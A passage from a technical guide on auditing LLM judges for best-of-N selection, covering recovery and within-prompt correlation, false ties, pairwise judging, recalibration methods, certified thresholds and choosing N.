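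| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 67% |
| Top-1 accuracy (chance is 25%) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%) |

If the judge's wrong picks had been spread evenly over the other three candidates, a top-1 accuracy of 31.6% would have meant a recovery of only 9%. The judge probably picked the best answer more often when it was much better than the others.

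The gap between the two correlations comes from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every policy and others get poor ones, and a judge can notice this without being able to rank the answers to any of them. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. If $b_S$ and $b_Q$ are those two shares, the global correlation splits into two parts:

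$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_S b_Q} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_Q)}$$

The within-prompt part contributes 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06, of the global correlation of 0.47. If the judge tracked differences between prompts equally well, its global correlation would still be 0.41 with a within-prompt correlation of zero, and only 0.63 with a perfect one.

The between-prompt share of the variance is lower in other datasets. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) puts it at 26% for human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset, and near zero in its successor. Only one person rated each HelpSteer answer, so disagreement between raters adds to the variation within prompts and may explain part of the difference from 81%. Landesberg also tested 512 mathematics prompts from PPE, where labels record whether an answer is correct. There, 30% of the label variance lay between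 prompts and the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, but recovery was still only 30%.

Score differences between prompts do help with other decisions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to keep the best 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts, as a team might when filtering training data. They then adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of reference answers to the same prompt. This adjustment can't change any best-of-N pick, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix each prompt's score level, but in these models that level evidently carried some information about quality.

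### Five judges, and one very bad answer

Landesberg then gave 500 of the prompts to five other judges.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

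Every judge's global correlation is higher than its within-prompt correlation. Global correlation still ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, so it was a fair way to rank them on one shared set of answers, but it is a poor estimate of how much selection will gain.

Within-prompt correlation is a good estimate of recovery, within about 6 percentage points for all five judges and for the main one. The two are equal when quality and scores follow normal distributions without ties, as in the earlier example with normal errors, where recovery was 71% and the correlation between score and quality was 0.71. Landesberg publishes a separate table of thresholds in which a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery. But the study's own judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%, so it is safer to assume that recovery equals the correlation.

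The choice of candidates can change these results more than the choice of judge. Landesberg's data include a fifth answer to each prompt, from a policy instructed to be unhelpful. Adding that answer raised the main judge's global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

If a fifth answer of quality 0.10 is added to the worked prompt, a judge that avoids it but picks at random among the other four still averages 0.74. A random choice among all five averages 0.61, so the judge's recovery rises from zero to 45%. An audit should therefore use the kind of answers the policy generates.

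### Where the labels came from

Landesberg's study is a single-author preprint, and its main weakness is the quality labels, which it reuses unchanged from an earlier data release. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to describe that release, with the same five policies and Chatbot Arena prompts. In that paper, the judge is GPT-4.1-nano, and the labels are scores from GPT-5, a much more expensive model, which scored each answer once with no human grading.

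The judge named in the later paper is the same version of GPT-5 that wrote those labels. If both descriptions are right, the correlation of 0.47 measures how well GPT-5 agrees with itself, and GPT-5.2 agrees with GPT-5's labels far better than GPT-5 does. A simpler explanation is that the judge scores in the main test came from GPT-4.1-nano and were carried over from the release along with the labels. In a side test with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main judge. This explanation is an inference, and neither paper settles it. Until the judge's identity is confirmed, the 21% is poor evidence about GPT-5. GPT-5.2's 69% may also be too high, since a model from the same developer wrote the labels.

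Noise in the labels lowers recovery because the winner's curse inflates $Q_{\text{best}}$, which makes the possible gain look larger than it is. If labels had a within-prompt correlation of 0.7 with true quality, even a perfect judge would recover only about 70%. The size of this effect is unknown because GPT-5 generated the labels at temperature 1 and Landesberg and Narayan didn't score any answer twice.

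Their paper does show that such scores are useful for comparing policies. Averaged over many prompts, the raw judge scores put 91% of pairs of policies in the right order. Errors on single answers largely cancel in an average over thousands of prompts, but they don't cancel when the judge picks one answer for one user.

### Several samples from one policy

Most teams that use best-of-N sample all their candidates from one policy. Landesberg tested this setup only in a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers per prompt from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and GPT-5.2 was the reference. Global correlation was 0.70, within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the margin of error on recovery is about ±32 points, so the result is consistent with either a useless judge or a fairly useful one.

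Better evidence comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested ten LLM judges in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Each judge chose among ten answers from a single policy, on eight test sets in mathematics, code and instruction following. The study compares judges with greedy decoding, in which the policy writes one answer by always taking the likeliest next token:

$$h = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{greedy}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{greedy}}}$$

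The greedy answer is a harder baseline than a random choice, which scored −0.19. The best judge, a 70-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Critic, scored 0.18, and the best ordinary reward model scored 0.11. On the scale used here, the top score is a recovery of roughly 31%. Four of the ten judges scored below zero on average, so a user would have done better taking the greedy answer than using any of those four.

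The judges helped most with instruction following, helped somewhat with mathematics, and mostly did harm with code. On two mathematics sets, no judge reliably beat a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. Zhou and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic came within 4 points of the 70-billion one on the first RewardBench, but scored 0.04 here, against 0.18 for the larger model. They suggest that a judge can rely on style when it compares answers from different policies, and that style helps much less when one policy wrote every answer. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier.

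### False ties

Landesberg's judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. It gave equal scores to 67% of pairs, while the labels were equal for 16%, so at least half of all pairs were false ties. The judge agreed with the labels on 68% of the pairs it did not tie. Agreement falls to 55% if ties are included and each counts as half right.

The judge tied so often mainly because it gave most answers to a prompt one of the same few scores, not because the scale had too few levels. Two scores drawn at random from 20 equally common values would match only 5% of the time. In Landesberg's simulation, moving from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 58% to 55%, although five levels lowered it to 41%. Asking the judge to use a wider scale won't necessarily change how it scores. Rescaling can't separate equal scores, and in Landesberg's test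 it left recovery almost unchanged.

Other judges do the same. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings bunched near the top of the scale and often tied. When a judge rated the same answer repeatedly, at least 20% of the ratings differed from its most common rating for that answer. Some of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested gave all ten candidates the same high rating. A user who picked one of these tied answers could get a very poor result or one close to the best possible.

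Repeated scoring breaks many of these ties. On 500 of Landesberg's prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per candidate cut that to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy starts so far above the 31.6% in the main test. Rescoring only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with about 8 calls per prompt instead of 20. When a model's token probabilities are available, the weighted score that Wang and colleagues tested takes even less compute. *TrustJudge* (2025) also proposes this method.

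### Comparing answers directly

A pairwise judge rarely has to declare a tie, so it might detect differences between answers that are lost in pointwise scores. Landesberg tested this several times, and the results seem to conflict.

| Test | Size | Pointwise recovery | Pairwise recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, matched pairs, GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21% | 61% |
| Best of 4, some pairs compared, GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 21% | 51% |
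| Best of 4, all pairs compared, GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26% | 12% |
| Best of 4, all pairs compared, GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 80% | 69% |

On the matched pairs, pointwise scores tied 60% of the time, compared with 4% for pairwise verdicts. More than half the pairs were false ties, in which pointwise scoring gave both answers the same score although one was better. On those pairs, the pairwise judge chose the better answer 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raises recovery for both methods.

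In the last two rows, which come from a test that counted every token, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring and used more than twice as many tokens. Pairwise recovery for GPT-5 is similar in all three of its rows, between 51% and 69%, but pointwise recovery jumps from 21% to 80%. Comparisons had little to add because there were few false ties left to fix. The jump may reflect a change of judge, since the identity of the main judge is uncertain. If GPT-4.1-nano produced the pointwise scores in the first two rows, those rows compare a weak model's scores with a strong model's comparisons, and part of the gain from pairwise judging comes from the better model.

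That can't explain the result for GPT-4.1-mini, which ties often when it scores answers alone. A biased comparison can do harm, whereas breaking ties at random does none on average. The test made six calls per prompt, one for each pair, so the judge saw every pair in only one order. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that position bias is worst when two answers are close in quality, as candidates for one prompt often are. The result could also be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 15 points on each figure, and GPT-4.1-mini's pointwise recovery was 26% here but 44% on the 500 prompts above.

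Independent tests mostly favour comparing answers over scoring them one at a time. Zhou and colleagues found pairwise judging better than single ratings on seven of their eight test sets, though comparing every pair among ten candidates requires 45 comparisons. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to judge the soundness of machine-learning research proposals, and every model was 4 to 19 points less accurate when it scored proposals alone than when it compared two. Accuracy fell least for Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias and so had the most to gain from seeing one proposal at a time.

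A knockout tournament among eight candidates takes seven matches, compared with 28 if every pair is compared. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026), several judges vote on each match, each assessing one aspect, such as logical soundness. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, a coin toss decides its vote. The method had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of policy and task, ahead of majority voting, a leading reward model and yes-or-no approval by judges assessing the same aspects. Judging seven matches in both orders takes 14 calls per aspect, while approval takes eight, so some of the gain over approval may come from the extra calls. A single general pairwise judge with a matched budget also did worse than the tournament, which suggests that splitting the question by aspect helped too.

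### Confidence in a single pick

Landesberg compared two ways of reading a pairwise judge's confidence on 490 pairs. When the judge wrote down the probability that answer A was better, the average gap between it and A's actual win rate was 12 points. The average gap for token probabilities was 27 points. Where the token probability of A averaged 98%, A won 61% of the time. Both averages weight five bins equally, but most token probabilities fell in the two end bins, where the gaps were 29 and 37 points. Weighting the bins by number of verdicts, as ECE does, would probably raise the gap for token probabilities above 30 points. Where the written probabilities averaged 69%, A won only 46% of the time.

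A team might use a judge's confidence to decide which prompts to send to a better judge. In Landesberg's data, the gap between the top two scores was of little use for this because it was nearly always zero. The spread of five repeated scores did better, correlating at 0.26 with the quality a perfect second judge would add. So did the width of a 95% interval that the judge wrote beside each score. When a quarter of the prompts could go to the better judge, choosing them by interval width achieved 26% of perfect routing's improvement over random choice, compared with 5% for the score gap. The intervals were useful even though they were over-confident, with only 74% containing the label.

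### The audit in order

1. Take prompts from real use and sample N candidates for each from the policy, at the settings it will run with. Add no deliberately bad answers.
2. Label every candidate with something independent of the judge, such as unit tests or human graders. Label some answers twice to see how noisy the labels are.
3. Run the judge exactly as in deployment. Where candidates tie for first place, use their average quality. Code that takes the first of several equal scores can favour whichever answer happens to come first in the file.
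4. Compute recovery, top-1 accuracy, tie rate and within-prompt correlation. For error bars, resample whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt aren't independent.
5. Compare the judge's picks with a greedy answer and, where answers have a short final result, with a majority vote.
6. If ties are common, try averaged scores and pairwise judging in both orders, and record the cost of each.
7. After choosing among several judges or formats, measure the winner again on fresh prompts to avoid the optimizer's curse.

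The number of prompts needed depends on how much the result varies between prompts. Landesberg's error bars imply a standard deviation across prompts of 0.7 to 0.8 times the average possible gain. A standard deviation of 0.8 gives the following 95% margins.

| Labelled prompts | Margin on recovery |
|---|---|
| 24 | ±32 points |
| 125 | ±14 points |
| 250 | ±10 points |
| 500 | ±7 points |
| 5,000 | ±2 points |

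Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a judge with 40% recovery is better than 20%. It needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.8}{0.40-0.20}\right)^2 \approx 125$$

prompts, which means 500 labels with four candidates each and 2,000 with sixteen. Telling apart two judges with recoveries of 20% and 40% takes about 250 prompts if their errors are unrelated, and fewer if both judges often pick the same candidate. When labels are only right or wrong, prompts whose candidates are all right or all wrong don't count towards these totals, since every choice among them is equally good.

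## Recalibrating a judge and what that can repair

A team with an over-confident judge can collect labelled verdicts and fit a formula that converts each raw score into an estimate of the chance of being right. This recalibration often makes the judge's probabilities much more accurate, but its most common forms can't change which answer best-of-N picks.

### Why stretching the scale leaves the winner in place

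Let the correction be a function $f$ that always gives a higher output for a higher score, and let candidate $i$ have the highest raw score. Then

$$r_i > r_j \;\text{ for every other candidate } j$$

$$\Rightarrow\; f(r_i) > f(r_j) \;\text{ for every other candidate } j$$

so candidate $i$ still wins.

Suppose three candidates score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. A correction that halves their log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, gives 0.81, 0.75 and 0.55. These may be far better probabilities, but best-of-N still returns the first candidate because the ranking is unchanged.

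Landesberg recalibrated five judges with isotonic regression, which never puts a lower score above a higher one. On average, global correlation rose by about 23% and recovery fell by about 0.3 points. Within-prompt correlation rose by 10%, although the picks were no better. Correlation depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so a rise in correlation after recalibration is not evidence of better selection.

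### Decisions that do depend on calibration

The proof assumes that every candidate gets the same correction and that only the order of the scores matters. Recalibration can change the outcome when either assumption fails.

A correction for length can change which candidate wins because it subtracts more from longer answers. Suppose a 900-word answer scores 8.0 and a 400-word answer scores 7.5, and labelled data show that the judge gives 0.2 points too much for every 100 words. The corrected scores are 6.2 and 6.7, so the shorter answer wins.

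Estimating that 0.2 requires quality labels. A team that only measures how scores rise with length, and subtracts that trend, also removes the part of the rise that comes from longer answers being better. It is safer to subtract each prompt's averages from the scores, lengths and quality labels, then regress quality on score and length together. A negative coefficient on length means that, among answers to one prompt with the same score, the longer ones tend to be worse.

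When Landesberg added length to the recalibration, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but the share of untied pairs ranked correctly fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg's explanation is that length broke ties without regard to quality. But such tie-breaks would do no better on average than the random ones they replaced, so the gain in recovery was either chance or a sign that length slightly favoured better answers. The fall in correctly ranked pairs needn't mean that adding length did harm, because breaking ties brings more close pairs into the count. There was probably little length bias to correct, since Landesberg found no systematic length bias in the main judge's errors.

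Calibration also matters when a team averages several judges or criteria. Suppose one judge gives answer A 95% and answer B 70%, while another gives them 60% and 80%. A wins on average, 77.5% to 75%. If the first judge is over-confident and its log-odds should be a third as large, its probabilities become 73% and 57%, and B wins by 69% to 66%. The team has to correct the judge's scores before averaging them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) instead recalibrates the pooled score of many judges. This improves the probability but, like any increasing correction, doesn't change the order of the pooled scores.

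Recalibrated scores can also be used to decide when to ask a human. If a team reviews every winner below 90%, a winner with a raw score of 0.95 passes, but the same winner goes to a reviewer once its score is recalibrated to 0.81. The team could get the same result by setting the raw threshold at 0.988. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that a strictly increasing correction does not change the available trade-offs between error rate and share of cases accepted, so an equivalent raw threshold always exists. Recalibration still helps because the team can read its threshold as a probability.

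Even well-calibrated confidence doesn't show where a review would help most. Landesberg splits the expected gain from a review into the chance that the pick is wrong and the average loss when it is. Reviewing a pick with a 40% chance of being wrong gains only 0.008 if the best alternative is 0.02 better, while reviewing one with a 10% chance gains 0.05 if the alternative is 0.5 better. In Landesberg's data, a wide gap between the top two scores went with slightly fewer but larger mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled. When a quarter of the prompts went to a better judge, adding the candidates' average score as a sign of prompt difficulty achieved 18% of the possible improvement over random choice.

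A reviewer who has time to check only one of two winners must compare scores from different prompts. Suppose a medical answer scores 0.90 and a coding answer 0.85, but medical answers with that score are right 60% of the time and coding answers with theirs 80%. The medical answer needs the review, even though its raw score is higher. Finding this out requires a separate correction for each subject, because a single correction would keep the raw order.

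A calibrated probability also helps in deciding whether to draw more samples. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and drawing four more samples deducts 0.10. If the current winner has a 95% chance of being right, the extra samples can add at most 0.05, so they aren't worth drawing. At 81%, they could add as much as 0.19, so they may be worth drawing.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

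All three methods need only the judge's probabilities and a set of labelled outcomes that the team keeps apart from its test data. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number $T$, and Platt scaling multiplies them by $a$ and adds $b$:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell}{T}\right) \qquad\qquad p' = \sigma(a\ell + b) \qquad\qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Fitting usually means choosing the parameter values that minimize log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the corrected score gives to the actual outcome. Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

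A $T$ above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trains a small model to check answers against a reference, reports near-perfect calibration with $T = 1.75$. That value lowers a stated 95% to 84%.

Temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50%. If a judge gives every candidate more than 50% and only 30% of them are right, its average probability will be at least 20 points too high at any $T$. Shen tested eleven small language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the confidence they stated in their own answers. In 8 of the 22 model and question-set combinations, the best temperature ran into this limit. Because the models were rating their own answers, the results carry over to LLM judges only by analogy.

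Platt scaling avoids this problem by adding a constant. For Gemma 3 1B on science questions, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 69 points to 26, and Platt scaling lowered it to 3. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time, and its confidence had an AUC of 52%, barely better than chance. Platt scaling mostly replaced the model's confidence with the base rate, so a judge corrected this way would pick answers no better than before.

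Recalibration preserves the judge's ranking only if the slope $a$ is positive. With few labels or a very poor judge, the fitted slope can be negative, and best-of-N would then return the judge's lowest-scored candidate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prevent this by requiring a nonnegative slope.

Platt scaling can also reverse a pairwise verdict, because the verdict depends on which side of 50% the probability falls. Suppose a judge gives the first answer shown a 60% chance of being better, and labelled pairs show that it favours whichever answer comes first. A fit with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.8$ lowers the 60% to 40%, so the second answer wins. The fit keeps the judge's probabilities in the same order but moves some of them across the 50% cut-off.

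Isotonic regression assumes no formula relating score to accuracy. It groups the labelled outcomes by score, computes each group's accuracy, and merges two neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring one is less accurate. Suppose a team has 20 labels at each of three scores, and accuracy is 50% at 0.60, 75% at 0.90 and 65% at 0.95. The upper two groups merge, with a combined accuracy of 70%. Candidates that scored 0.90 and 0.95 now tie, and a random tie-break may pick either. Such ties could explain the slight loss of recovery in Landesberg's test.

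Shen fitted these corrections on 200 labelled questions per task. Isotonic regression reduced an average of about 20 confidence levels to 5, while Platt scaling kept them all. Their calibration errors were similar, as in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), where ECE differed by only 1 to 3 points. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that isotonic regression overfitted when the pooled scores took few distinct values, and calls Platt scaling the most robust default. A team that prefers isotonic regression can still pick with the raw scores and report the corrected ones.

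### Methods that draw on more than one score

Some methods can change the pick because they collect information that the original score left out.

Averaging a judge's log-odds over both answer orders requires no labels but doubles the number of calls. Let $d$ be the judge's log-odds that A is better, apart from any position effect, and let $c$ be the amount an answer gains from being shown first. The judge's log-odds for A are then $d + c$ when A comes first and $d - c$ when A comes second, so their average is $d$. In the earlier example, where A got 95% in first place and 10% in second, averaging the log-odds gives A 59%, while averaging the probabilities gives 52.5%. For a single pair, both averages favour the same answer. With more candidates they can produce different rankings, so a team should pick one rule before testing. Neither average removes a bias that is the same in both orders,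 such as a preference for long answers.

The probability-weighted mean score, introduced earlier as a way to break ties, also needs no labels and can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge puts 55% on an 8 and 45% on a 5 for one answer, and 90% on a 7 and 10% on an 8 for another. The written scores are 8 and 7, but the means are 6.65 and 7.1, so the second answer wins. Wang and colleagues found the mean more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of model and setting. In 30 of 40 pointwise and pairwise comparisons using the mean, judges did better when they scored without reasoning first.

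*Calibrating LLM Judges* trains a linear probe in four steps.

1. Ask the judge to reason, express its uncertainty in words and give a verdict, and record whether the verdict is right.
2. Save the activations at the last token.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minimizing the Brier score.
4. Choose the layer that does best on validation data, usually one near the middle of the model.

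PPE supplied about 23,000 pairs for training and testing the probe. The other two test sets were new to the probe. The table gives ECE in points for two of the judges.

| Judge and test set | Written percentage | Majority of repeated runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE correctness | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
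| Qwen 32B, PPE correctness | 10.8 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

On JudgeBench, the probe had roughly half the calibration error of the judges' written percentages, but its AUC was hardly better (58.1% against 58.0% for Llama 70B, and 71.2% against 69.2% for Qwen). The probe mainly lowered the judges' confidence to match their accuracy, and was little better at identifying wrong verdicts. On RewardBench, where the judges are right much more often, the same downward shift made the probe under-confident.

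The probe needs only one verdict, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of ten repeated runs. It doesn't change the verdict, but a team can reverse verdicts that the probe gives less than a 50% chance of being correct. It requires the judge's hidden states, which closed commercial models don't provide, and may need refitting whenever the judge changes.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold may have reached 90% agreement with people on a small labelled set by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) describes a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee on that agreement.

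1. Collect pairs of answers with the majority preference of several people, and get the judge's verdict and confidence for each.
2. Start from a very high threshold. Count the verdicts above it and how many disagree with people.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate from the binomial distribution.
4. Lower the threshold in steps while the limit stays below the rate the team can tolerate, and keep the last threshold that passes.
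5. In use, accept verdicts above the threshold. Send the others to a stronger judge with its own tested threshold, or leave them undecided.

If a team tolerates up to 10% disagreement and wants 95% certainty, a threshold with no observed disagreements needs at least 29 verdicts above it. With 5 disagreements it needs at least 103, which means an observed rate of about 5%. A search that starts at a threshold with fewer than 29 verdicts above it fails at the first step.

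The method works with any confidence score, but a poor one leaves most pairs undecided. *Trust or Escalate* therefore prompts the judge five times, each time with five examples of one person's past preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this "Simulated Annotators" method lowered ECE from 21.7 points to 9.5 and raised AUC from 64% to 72%. Examples with random labels already lowered ECE to 11.3, so most of the improvement in calibration came from varying the prompt rather than from simulating real people.

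The main test used pairs of summaries and a target of 90% agreement, over 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share of pairs judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from observed agreement alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-turbo, with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Without the confidence limit, the threshold missed its target about half the time. At a target of 95%, the three judges together decided only 28.9% of pairs. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80%, they decided 79.1% of pairs, and the two cheaper models handled most of these. All three models are old, so the coverage figures are weak evidence about current judges, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

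Guaranteeing a judge's accuracy takes many labels when that accuracy is only slightly above the target. Shen used a similar method with 200 labels per task. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 91.8% of the science questions, but that was too few labels to guarantee 90%. An even chance of that guarantee would take about 750 labels, not counting any extra needed to allow for testing several thresholds.

In best-of-N, sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge can change the winner. But the guarantee covers the average accepted verdict and doesn't directly cover the final pick. In a knockout tournament with sixteen candidates, the best one has to win four matches. If each verdict were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, it would win all four only 66% of the time.

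### Corrections that fail on new data

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tuned the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings exactly matched the human ratings on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning. With the same prompt, exact agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15, agreement on the other 39 was 41%.

Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but two other causes may have contributed. First, engineers labelled only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to imitate them labelled the other 39. Second, an 80% result on 15 cases has a 95% interval from about 52% to 96%, so the tuning result was weak evidence.

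Formulas fitted to scores have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab asked thirteen judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains including mathematics, code and summaries. They fitted corrections in one domain and tested them in another, 1,176 times. Platt scaling fitted in another domain did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain. Each domain had only 40 items, so individual results are noisy, but the comparison favours using a few labels from the new domain over a formula fitted in another.

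Afrin and Shihab prove that an old correction to a judge's probabilities can fail in a new domain even when accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, stays the same. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%, and is perfectly calibrated in its home domain. In a new domain, the answers at 25% might be right 75% of the time and those at 75% only 25% of the time. Half the answers are right in both domains, but every probability is now off by 50 points. In the experiments, the correlation between the accuracy gap and transfer failure was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers.

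Without further assumptions, no method can rule out such a reversal from unlabelled data alone. Two new domains can look identical until someone checks the answers, and any correction made before that check will be off by at least 25 points in one of them.

### Labels on the winners

Even a correction fitted on the right domain can be wrong for the answers that best-of-N selects. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and each prompt has 16 candidates. On an easy prompt, all 16 score 95%, and 98% of them are right. On a hard prompt, one candidate scores 95% and is right 47% of the time, while the other 15 score 5% and are right 5% of the time.

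Of every 17 candidates that score 95%, 16 come from easy prompts and are right 98% of the time, and one comes from a hard prompt and is right 47% of the time. Together they are right (16 × 98 + 47)/17 = 95% of the time, so the judge is perfectly calibrated over all candidates, and recalibrating on them would change nothing. But each prompt has one winner, so half the winners come from hard prompts, and only 72.5% of winners are right. Posterior means that use all the scores for a prompt would separate the two kinds of winner.

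To find out how good the selected answers are, a team has to label winners.

1. Draw fresh prompts at random and run the selection as in the audit described earlier.
2. Label each winner without showing the labeller its score, and plot the winning scores against the results.
3. Label one candidate drawn at random from the same N. The difference from the winner shows what selection adds.
4. For a random subset of the prompts, label every candidate, as in the audit. This reveals good answers that the judge rejected, which labels on winners never show.
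5. Fit any correction on some of the prompts and test it on the others. Collect new labels when the policy, the judge or N changes.

Suppose a team labels the winner and a random candidate for each of 200 prompts. Only the winner is right on 55 prompts, only the random candidate is right on 15, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. Selection adds (55 − 15)/200 = 20 percentage points of accuracy, with a 95% margin of about 8 points.

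Labelling only some prompts can be enough if the team chooses them at random. Landesberg used an estimator that predicts the quality of each pick from the judge's scores, then corrects the average prediction by the average error on the labelled prompts. If the predictions average 0.80 over 1,000 prompts, and labels on a random 100 average 0.06 lower than predicted, the estimate is 0.74. With labels on a quarter of Landesberg's 5,000 prompts, estimated recovery was 22.2%, close to the 21.0% with labels on all of them, and the interval widened from about ±2 to ±4 points.

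Choosing prompts where the top scores were close made the estimates worse. With a quarter of the labels, their variance was 20% higher than with randomly chosen prompts, and with half the labels it was twice as high. A team that wants extra labels on some group, such as winners with very high scores, has to weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. If it labels every winner above 0.95 and one in ten of the others, each labeled winner from the second group should count ten times in the average.

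## Choosing N and a more cautious selection rule

Labels on winners show how good the selected answers are at the N a team already uses. To find out whether a smaller N or a rule that relies less on the top score would do better, the team also has to label some of the other candidates.

### Quality at every N from one pool

A team can estimate quality at many values of N from a single pool of M answers per prompt. It scores and labels the pool, then works out what best-of-N would return from a random draw of N answers. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest and let $q_i$ be the quality of answer $i$. That answer wins when the draw contains it and N − 1 answers below it, so the expected quality of the winner is

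$$\sum_{i=N}^{M} q_i\,\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Suppose six answers, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right, right and wrong. If we draw N of them at random without replacement and select the one with the highest score, it is right 50% of the time at N = 1, 60% at N = 2, 50% at N = 3, 33% at N = 4 and never at N = 6. We can choose N by averaging such curves over many prompts and finding the peak.

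Shuffling the pool and taking the first N answers gives almost the same result. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled 256 answers per prompt and shuffled them 100 times. They averaged over the shuffles within each prompt, then computed standard errors across prompts. Adding more shuffles is not a substitute for adding more prompts. With a pool of 256, the top-scoring answer is selected in half of all draws at N = 128 and in every draw at N = 256, so the estimates for large N depend on very few answers per prompt.

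Labelling whole pools is practical when a program can check the answers. If people have to check them, the team can shuffle each pool once and label only the winner among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 answers. Each doubling changes the winner half the time, so this takes about 4 labels per prompt instead of 64, but the resulting curve is noisier.

The N at which the curve peaks is an estimate. Its uncertainty can be measured by resampling whole prompts with replacement about 1,000 times, recomputing the curve each time and recording where it peaks. If the peaks range from 8 to 64, the data don't identify a single best N, and the smallest N that does about as well as the peak is a sensible choice because it uses the least compute. The height of the peak should be measured on a fresh set of prompts, because the optimizer's curse biases the original estimate upward.

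Missing the exact peak usually lowers accuracy only slightly. In the earlier example with 1% overrated answers, accuracy is between 87% and 88% for every N from 8 to 12.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N, the randomised rule from Halder and Pehlevan's analysis, picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where λ is one divided by the temperature. Every candidate is equally likely when λ = 0, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. The rule needs no extra scoring, but it has two settings, N and λ.

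Suppose that on most prompts the right candidate scores 4 and three wrong ones score 1, 0 and −1. On 20% of prompts, the judge overrates a wrong candidate and gives it a 5, while the right one scores 4 and the other two wrong ones score 1 and 0.

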